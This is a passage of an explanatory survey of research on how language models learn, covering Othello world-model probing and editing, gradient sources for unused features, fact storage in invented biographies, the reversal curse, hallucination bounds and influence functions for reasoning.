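Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs start on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A move that would flip nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move misses a turn. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

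Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens that might begin "C5 C4 D3". The letter gives the row and the number gives the column, but the model receives each token as an arbitrary symbol. Its input doesn't specify that C4 is directly below B4, who made a move, or which discs flipped.

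In the opening "C5 C4", Black's move to C5 flips the white disc on D5, and White's reply on C4 flips the black disc on D4. Black can now play D3, because the white disc on D4 lies between D3 and the black disc on D5. This move was illegal at the start of the game. Its legality depends on the colours of D4 and D5, but neither square ever appears in the training text because the central squares have no tokens. A model could memorise what follows such a short opening, but twenty moves later there are too many possible games to memorise.

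Li and colleagues used two collections of games. One had about 140,000 championship games, and the other had 20 million training games in which a program picked legal moves at random. The random games contain no strategy to learn, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. After "C5 C4", for example, there are five legal moves, and each should get a probability of 0.2.

The network has eight layers and represents each move in the sequence with 512 numbers per layer. After training on the random games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The version trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a model on 20 million random games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening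 moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on move sequences it could not have memorised.

### Finding the board and editing it

A model that predicts legal moves this well might be tracking the board, or it might be using some other regularity in the lists of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations after a sequence of moves. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on a network with random parameters. A slightly more powerful probe, with one layer of nonlinear units, had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent on the model's best layer.

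The same kind of probe never got its error rate below 25 per cent on the random network, even though that network also preserves traces of the moves. So the trained network, not the probe, must have done most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They picked a square, such as E6, and used gradient descent to change the activations at the latest move, keeping the model's parameters fixed, until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because later layers can still use unedited information from earlier moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour persisted only after further edits.

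If the model uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. For a board with eight legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones on this list plus the legal ones missing from it, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, or one wrong move in about 17 boards. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These positions were not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised what to play in them.

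The same technique shows which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top predicted move changed. In the model trained on random games, the squares that affected this probability were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares affected it too, as one would expect if that model had learned something about good play.

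### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board with an accuracy of up to 99.6 per cent.

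Suppose a weighted sum of the activations is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means a black disc, but on White's turn it means a white one. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this number by another that encodes whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe could do this, but a linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations. The coding also suits the task. Because the rules are the same for both players, a network that works with "mine" and "theirs" can use one set of parameters to predict moves for either side.

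The linear code made editing the board much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the model's activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that had just flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which the disc had not flipped.

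A model can represent the board without using it to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiments on smaller networks. A single-layer network also had a linear representation of the board, but editing that representation did not change the predicted moves as it should have. In a four-layer network, the edits worked about as well as in the original experiments.

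Probe accuracies also need a baseline, since one can guess much of an Othello board without working out any flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that a predictor that used which player had placed each disc but ignored every flip would get 80 per cent of squares right, compared with 46 per cent by chance. A linear probe for black and white gets 74 per cent, which is below this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks flips.

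For "mine" and "theirs", the baseline accuracy is 81 per cent and the linear probe reaches 99. Garg calculates that the probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy (the rounded figures give slightly more). The nonlinear evidence looks weaker in this analysis. Garg's own nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45 per cent of the corresponding gap, whereas the 1.7 per cent error rate that Li and colleagues reported would correspond to more than 90. The main evidence that the model represents the board is therefore the "mine" and "theirs" probe, together with the steering experiments, which show that the model uses this representation.

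### Seven other models

The evidence so far comes from one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same games, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all 20 million random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. With two million games, the error rates were 8 to 17 per cent, and with 2,000 they were 34 to 77 per cent. Models that had already trained on ordinary language often did worse than those that started from random parameters. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even those trained on all the random games made errors 3 to 6 per cent of the time.

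Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's, rather than probing for individual squares. They used a method developed to match the vocabularies of different languages. The representations matched closely, and in some cases the method reached 99 per cent accuracy without any paired examples. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The match is good evidence that different networks learn similar representations of the game, including which squares are near each other. But it is less direct evidence that they track who owns each square at a given moment, because two models' representations of the board's layout could match closely even if both represented the flips incorrectly.

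### A board worked out by many local rules

Someone following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for a game of 60 moves. As Nanda and colleagues point out, each update would depend on the one before, so the network would need as many layers as moves. The model has to work out the current board in far fewer steps.

Part of this is easy, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears. The network detects this through attention, which lets each position in a text use information from earlier positions. Just after the attention step in the first layer, a probe can distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

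Working out who owns the discs is harder, and here the network seems to rely on many small rules. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose rule was found in a 2024 analysis. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is roughly what happens when a move to A4 traps the discs below it. But the rule does not depend on who owned those discs, or on whether the move flipped discs in another direction instead. It would sometimes be wrong on its own, so the network must rely on other neurons to correct it.

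Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activation. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5 in their numbering), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc, with one of the player's own discs beyond it on the same diagonal.

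To test whether these neurons do what the trees suggest, Singh and colleagues switched off those associated with one pattern. They then compared positions where this pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when the targeted pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when a different one did. Outside the middle of the board, it fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the targeted cases, compared with 0.8 per cent of the others. The effect was larger for the targeted pattern, but even there the move usually kept a good part of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise it.

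Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a world model. The rules of Othello are short and apply equally to every square, whereas the network has separate neurons for particular squares and directions. Someone who expects a world model to contain the general rule for flipping discs will conclude that the network has only a collection of heuristics. But many of these heuristics use or compute the state of squares, and the predicted moves change correctly when researchers edit those states. In this report, a network has a world model if it internally represents the situation behind the data and uses that representation to make its predictions. The Othello network meets this definition, although it computes its world model piecemeal.

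Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue for a similar position on language models in general. They say the same network contains both representations that track the state of the world and cruder heuristics, so it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether the model as a whole understands. They add that this mixture affects how far one can trust a model. A collection of local rules can have gaps, whereas a rule learned in general form should work everywhere.

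### Where the board becomes unreliable

In Othello, the gaps are largest near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the model first had every square right with the layer at which it first had the legal moves right. If the model always worked out the board first, it should never have the legal moves right before the board. But from about the thirtieth move onwards it often did, and more often as the game went on. The probes' accuracy on the board also fell.

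Late in the game, few squares are empty and a move to any one of them is more likely to be legal, so a cruder method may be good enough. The model still uses its internal representation of the board, though. Editing that representation after move 30 changed the predictions correctly, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the model uses the board less because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it computes the board poorly.

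In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured how much probability the model gives to illegal moves. They distinguished moves to occupied squares, moves that flip nothing, and moves that would be legal only if it were the opponent's turn. The total probability of illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate that Li and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues counted an error only when the most probable move was illegal.

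Cao and colleagues also tested whether the activations show when a move breaks the rules. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and one kind of violation from another. A cruder detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scores the illegal one higher about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether the model uses this signal.

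The model trained on championship games is much more fragile. Cao and colleagues summarise work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that this model can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. Strong players reach only a small fraction of possible positions, and the championship dataset is also far smaller than the random one. Either difference could explain why this model learned less about the rules.

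### Why training for the next move teaches the rest of the board

Many discs could change colour without changing which moves are legal next. The loss at that point in the game therefore doesn't train the model to represent who owns those discs, yet probes can recover the owner much better than chance.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced where the training signal for such squares comes from. Suppose that after move 20, the owner of D4 does not affect move 21 but will affect move 25. An update can improve the model's representation of D4 after move 20 in three ways:

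- Direct learning comes from the prediction made at the same position. For D4 after move 20 it should contribute nothing, because the prediction of move 21 does not depend on D4.
- Pre-caching comes from later predictions. When the model predicts move 25, attention lets it read what it computed after move 20. If information about D4 stored there would have helped, backpropagation carries the error back through attention and changes what the model stores.
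- Circuit sharing comes from using the same parameters at every position. To predict move 25, the model has to work out who owns D4 after move 24. The parameters that learn to do this also operate after move 20, so they tend to compute the owner of D4 there as well, whether or not anything uses it.

To separate these signals, Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient twice, once normally and once with the activations at the chosen position and layer treated as fixed numbers. The difference is the part that passed through those activations. It counts as direct if it came from the loss at that position, and as pre-cached if it came from the loss at a later one. Whatever remains when the activations are fixed is the shared part. By construction, the three add up to the full gradient:

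∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

They first tried this on two artificial tasks in which they knew what a model had to compute. Both begin with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the next ten tokens repeat the most common of the first ten. During the first ten, knowing which token is ahead doesn't help predict the next one, which is random. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often came immediately after an A in the first half. A two-layer model can solve this if its first layer records, at each position, whether the previous token was an A, and its second layer later looks up the positions where it was. During the first ten tokens, this record doesn't help predict the next token either.

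Rofin and colleagues then blocked the signals separately and together. To block pre-caching, they used myopic training, which stops gradients from flowing through attention to earlier positions. The model could still read those positions, but later errors could no longer change what it stored there. To block sharing, they used separate parameters for the two halves of the text. The model represented the temporarily useless information worst when both signals were blocked, and restoring either one improved the representation. Without pre-caching, accuracy on the first token of the answer in Conditioned Majority fell from at least 99 per cent to 76 per cent. Accuracy on Majority stayed between 96 and 100 per cent because a single attention step at the end can count the tokens.

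For Othello, Rofin and colleagues trained a model with six layers and fitted linear probes for the board. They then trained it again from the same starting parameters, with the games in the same order. At each update they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probe's reading of a square towards its value in the finished model. If a is the current reading and a* the final one, the quantity they track is

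R = ½(a − a*)²

A part of the update has positive influence if it reduces R. Adding up the influence over the whole of training gave these 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Source of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
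| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing are both positive. The model still learns who owns these squares, but from a weaker total signal, so the probes read them less accurately than squares that do affect the next move. The gap widens in the deeper layers, which are closer to the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this also explains why another test, the inductive bias probe, found that Othello models tend to treat boards alike when those boards allow the same next moves.

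The intervals suggest that circuit sharing contributes more than pre-caching to the model's representation of squares that do not matter yet. The model may therefore represent much of the board because it applies the same computation everywhere, and a smaller part because storing it helped with later moves. Pre-caching still matters for learning the game. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it, training became unstable, the model never reached normal performance, and it represented the board much less accurately.

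These measurements come from a single training run. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move. The results varied considerably during a game. The signs in the table fit the theory well, but the sizes could change with another run or a larger model.

### What pre-caching contributes in children's stories

Rofin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language, using short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple words. They trained small four-layer models on 64-token passages, some models normally and others with pre-caching blocked, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

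Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which is like choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens instead of 13. Probes for simple syntax, including parts of speech such as noun and verb and grammatical relations such as subject and object, worked about as well whether or not pre-caching was blocked. The direct signal for these features was clearly stronger than pre-caching. This makes sense, because a model that has just read "the" needs to know the grammar of the sentence to predict the next word.

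One feature the researchers probed for, how far through the original story each token came, behaved differently. Each passage began at a random point in a story, so this position is a hidden state, which a model can infer because the beginnings and endings of stories read differently. In the middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, and the influence of pre-caching appeared only partway through training.

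Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model needs pre-caching to write coherent text, but they measured the models' loss rather than the coherence of their stories. Myopic training also prevents a model from learning any computation in which one layer stores something purely for a later position to use, so the higher loss could come from losing many abilities besides keeping track of the plot.

Repeating a large model's whole training run takes too much computing power, so the researchers used an approximation for Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter Google model. They removed one feature at a time from the activations and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Many of the features with the most delayed effects concerned computer code, including one for class and method definitions. Features that mattered almost exclusively for the next token also often concerned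 code or formal structure. A delayed effect is not evidence of planning, and in a separate look-ahead test on the same model, the features with delayed effects were less useful for predicting tokens further ahead than those with immediate effects.

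## Invented biographies: how repeated updates store facts

The rules of Othello are the same in every game, so what a model learns from one game helps it with the others. But knowing one person's birthday doesn't help it predict another's, so it has to learn each one from text about that person.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how a network stores such facts by training it on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. The values are random, so a model cannot work out one attribute from another. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order. A typical sentence is "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics."

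The researchers had 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail the test. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so a model that has learned a person's subject can predict "Statistics" with certainty, while one that has learned only that there are 100 equally likely subjects has a loss of log 100, or 4.6. Averaging this kind of loss over the six attributes gives a "no knowledge" baseline. If the loss falls below it, the model must have learned something about particular people.

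### The plateau before the facts

The main network was a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters. Very early in training, it learned which values go with each type of attribute, and its loss reached the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time before the network began to learn about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three stages with larger transformers, other learning rates and a recurrent network.

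The network was still changing during the plateau. Earlier studies of trained transformers found that they recall a fact in three steps. Attention first gathers the parts of the name at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then work like a lookup table that turns the name into information about the person. When the model later has to predict the subject of the degree, attention fetches it from the position of the name. Computing the subject at the name is a case of pre-caching, because the subject doesn't help predict the word right after "Zhu".

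The lookup table can learn only if the error at "Statistics" travels back through attention to the name. Early in training, attention at that point goes mostly to words like "holds a degree in", which are the same for everyone. Most of the error therefore travels back to those words, and learning stalls until attention shifts to the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a model's attention patterns at different stages of training. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters but forced it to use the saved patterns. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the retrained model had no plateau. When they came from steps 500 and 1,000, the model learned more slowly than it did with patterns from an untrained network, probably because attention at that stage gives little weight to the name. The intervention is good evidence that attention delays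 the learning of facts. The evidence about which attention steps form during the plateau is weaker because it comes only from observing where attention goes.

### How often each person appears

In these experiments, every person appeared equally often. To make some more common than others, Zucchet and colleagues set the probability of choosing person number i in proportion to

i^(−α)

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often. With α = 1, the first person appears 1,000 times as often as the thousandth, and with α = 0.7 about 126 times as often. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. The network seems to learn an attention pattern that works for everyone from the people who appear often, but the others then appear too rarely for it to learn much about them. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off, and the network had learned more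 facts by the end.

Repetition also matters because models forget. Zucchet and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which a large model gave a fact slightly more probability each time the fact appeared in training, then gradually lost some of the gain. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, at intervals of 20,000 steps. The models learned some facts and forgot others throughout training, and learned the largest share in the final interval.

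### Adding new people

After the network had learned the original biographies, Zucchet and colleagues trained it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had lost much of what it had learned about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped it recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the lookup table. A tiny network without attention showed the same behaviour.

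Part of the problem starts before the network is trained on new people. As soon as the network learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in that data. The best prediction for them would give each of the 100 subjects a probability of 0.01. Training on new people has to correct these large errors, and the corrections change parameters that the network also uses to recall facts about the original people.

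Adding facts to real language models is difficult too. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same set of documents 100 times. The loss on the documents fell and then levelled off, but recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The best predictor of whether the model learned the new facts about a person or place was how often that person or place had appeared in earlier training. These runs used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, so full training might give different results. Still, a falling loss is not enough to show that a model is learning facts.

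### What real models learn first

The developers of several open models, including Pythia and OLMo, have published checkpoints, so researchers can follow the order in which a real model learns. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probability a model gave to a word depended mostly on how common the word was. Its predictions then came to resemble the statistics of word pairs, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Two non-transformer architectures went through the same phases.

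A formula predicted the models' log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the point in training where word frequency mattered most, the formula explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance. Its fit later declined, most of all for the largest models, but after the earliest steps it always explained at least half. A model that understood a sentence perfectly would also tend to favour words that often follow the same phrase, so this fit doesn't mean that half of what a model does is counting words.

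A model can even rely on how often a name appears in place of knowledge about what it names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 from scratch and asked it questions such as which of two countries is larger. For the first 1,000 training steps, its answers depended mainly on how frequent the names were.

Models also learn grammar early. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested whether models choose a verb that agrees with its subject. A Pythia model with a billion parameters scored close to chance after 128 million tokens of training and above 90 per cent after four billion. To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. They then estimated how much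 each feature contributed to choosing the right verb.

At first, many of the important features responded to pieces of words, such as "-ists", or to a single word, such as "woman". Later features responded to categories, including prepositions and plural nouns for people. New category features kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues looked at only one middle layer, labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients, so the broad shift is more certain than the role of any one feature.

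Models generally take longer to learn facts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 short tasks to checkpoints of nine models. The models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words and find facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, came later, and multistep arithmetic later still. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81, when the researchers used the same accuracy threshold for every model, but it was not consistent when they measured progress against each model's own best score.

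OLMo-7B went through something like the stages of the biography experiment, first narrowing the answer to plausible candidates and then picking the right one. According to *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), the correct name was among the model's ten most likely answers fairly early in training but took longer to rank first. Real models probably don't have a single plateau for all facts, though, because some facts appear thousands of times as often as others.

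### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn a fact and still be unable to answer an obvious question about it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). One of their training sentences, given in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on sentences with the name first, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

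Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to the order of prediction. If x₁ is the name and x₂ the film, training raises

log p(x₁, x₂) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

The reverse question needs p(x₁ | x₂), the probability of the name given the film. In principle, a model could get it from Bayes' rule:

p(x₁ | x₂) = p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₁) / p(x₂)

But to use this rule, the model would have to compare everyone it has learned about who might have directed the film, while predicting a single token. Nothing in training pushes it to do this. The updates raise the probability of the film after the name, but none raises the probability of "Daphne" after the film.

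Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 10,000 invented people. It could give every person's birth date from their name, but never the name from the birth date. Reversing the text token by token didn't help, because this also scrambles the names. They also tried hiding a random share of the text and training the model to fill it in from the rest. That model reached 68 per cent on the reverse questions and was still improving on them long after it had mastered the forward ones.

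*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data and found that models fail to reverse facts because of the word order in their training text, not because they don't understand inverse relations such as parent and child. When the text contained facts in both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens don't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. They propose also training on reversed text, with the names kept intact.

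But this kind of remedy may just teach the model two facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the name itself. Their probes suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries.

Recent commercial models have a milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest, which would show that it had stored the fact. GPT-5 could answer direct questions on 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored and reverse questions on 74 per cent. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. These models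 have probably read many of the facts in both orders, so the small gap doesn't show that they can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question includes the right name, so the model can start from the name and check the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning before answering might help in the same way, by letting the model produce some names and check each one.

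### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

A model may also have to complete a sentence about a fact that its training text doesn't contain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to match that text will then often produce a plausible falsehood, or hallucination, even if everything in the text is true.

Suppose the training data has ten statements about birthdays. Six are about Albert Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and two other people have one each. The singleton rate, the share of statements about a person who appears only once, is 20 per cent. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the rate were still 20 per cent in a very large collection, about one in five further statements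 would be about someone whose birthday the model had never seen.

For a new person, the model does best by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of log 365, or 5.9. If it gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and divided the rest equally among the dates, its loss would be 10.5 whenever the text stated a date. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to name a date if the text usually does, and for a new person that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20 per cent of birthday statements concern new people, so the error rate over all of them is about 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20 per cent. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, but their number indicates how many it has never seen.

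Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the error rate is with high probability at least

sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, and the formula no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

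The argument applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text well, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala gave an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind it. One form of the earlier bound no longer constrains the error rate once the training data is large enough compared with the number of statements the model hasn't seen. Avoiding this requires assuming something further about how probable the unseen facts are. Many real facts also follow patterns. A model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, so its error rate on nationalities could be well below the singleton rate.

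Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. Post-training could move a model towards this behaviour, but they argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake would lose nine points, and guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

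The biography experiments suggest a further cause of hallucination. The ideal predictor in Kalai and colleagues' argument gives wrong answers about unfamiliar people, but it spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, which makes its uncertainty easy to detect. The network that Zucchet and colleagues trained favoured particular wrong answers, so its predictions were worse than an even spread would have been.

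Models also make errors about facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the obscure ones. Without reasoning, it could recall only 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones. The singleton argument doesn't explain these errors, because the information is already in the model. In the models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored.

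## Worked solutions in the training text and step-by-step reasoning

A method such as multiplication is useful for many questions, unlike a fact such as a person's birthday. When a model correctly answers "(7 - 4) * 7", it may have recalled a document that contains this exact calculation, or it may have applied a method it learned from documents with other numbers. Both would produce 21, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model did.

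In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the difference in the training data. They estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had contributed to the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the results. This is far too expensive, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the outcome with an influence function:

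influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The trained parameters are θ, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. Training on x pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L. The function f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇f is the direction that raises it fastest. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push most in the directions where that loss rises most sharply. The influence is positive if training on x makes the answer more probable. An influence of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

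H is too large to compute for models of this size, so the researchers approximated it, counting only the feed-forward parameters and treating attention as fixed. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and trained again. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and worked through 40 math questions step by step. Both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

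The 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. A lack of answers in the five million documents does not fully explain these lower figures. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the answer to a step but were not among the 500 most influential.

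The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, the overlap mostly disappeared. Some of the original overlap still seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

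The main weakness is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the training data, so it could have missed rare documents with the exact answers that the models may have relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the answers that were in the sample had so little influence. Documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with equations, which suggests that the models learned a few separate procedures rather than a general ability to reason.

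Changing the training data tests more directly what the data teaches. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms before the usual text, code or mathematics, and this first phase improved the later training. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improved different skills, which also fits the narrower reading.

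### Why writing out the steps helps

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model no new information about the question, yet it often improves the answer. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to how training text is organised. Documents tend to be about a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, but probably only the page on Paris describes the city's climate. A model asked about "the climate of France's capital" has therefore had plenty of practice at naming the capital and at describing the climate of Paris, but may have had little at going straight from the question to the answer.

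If A is the country, B its capital and C the climate, the model can connect them by

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

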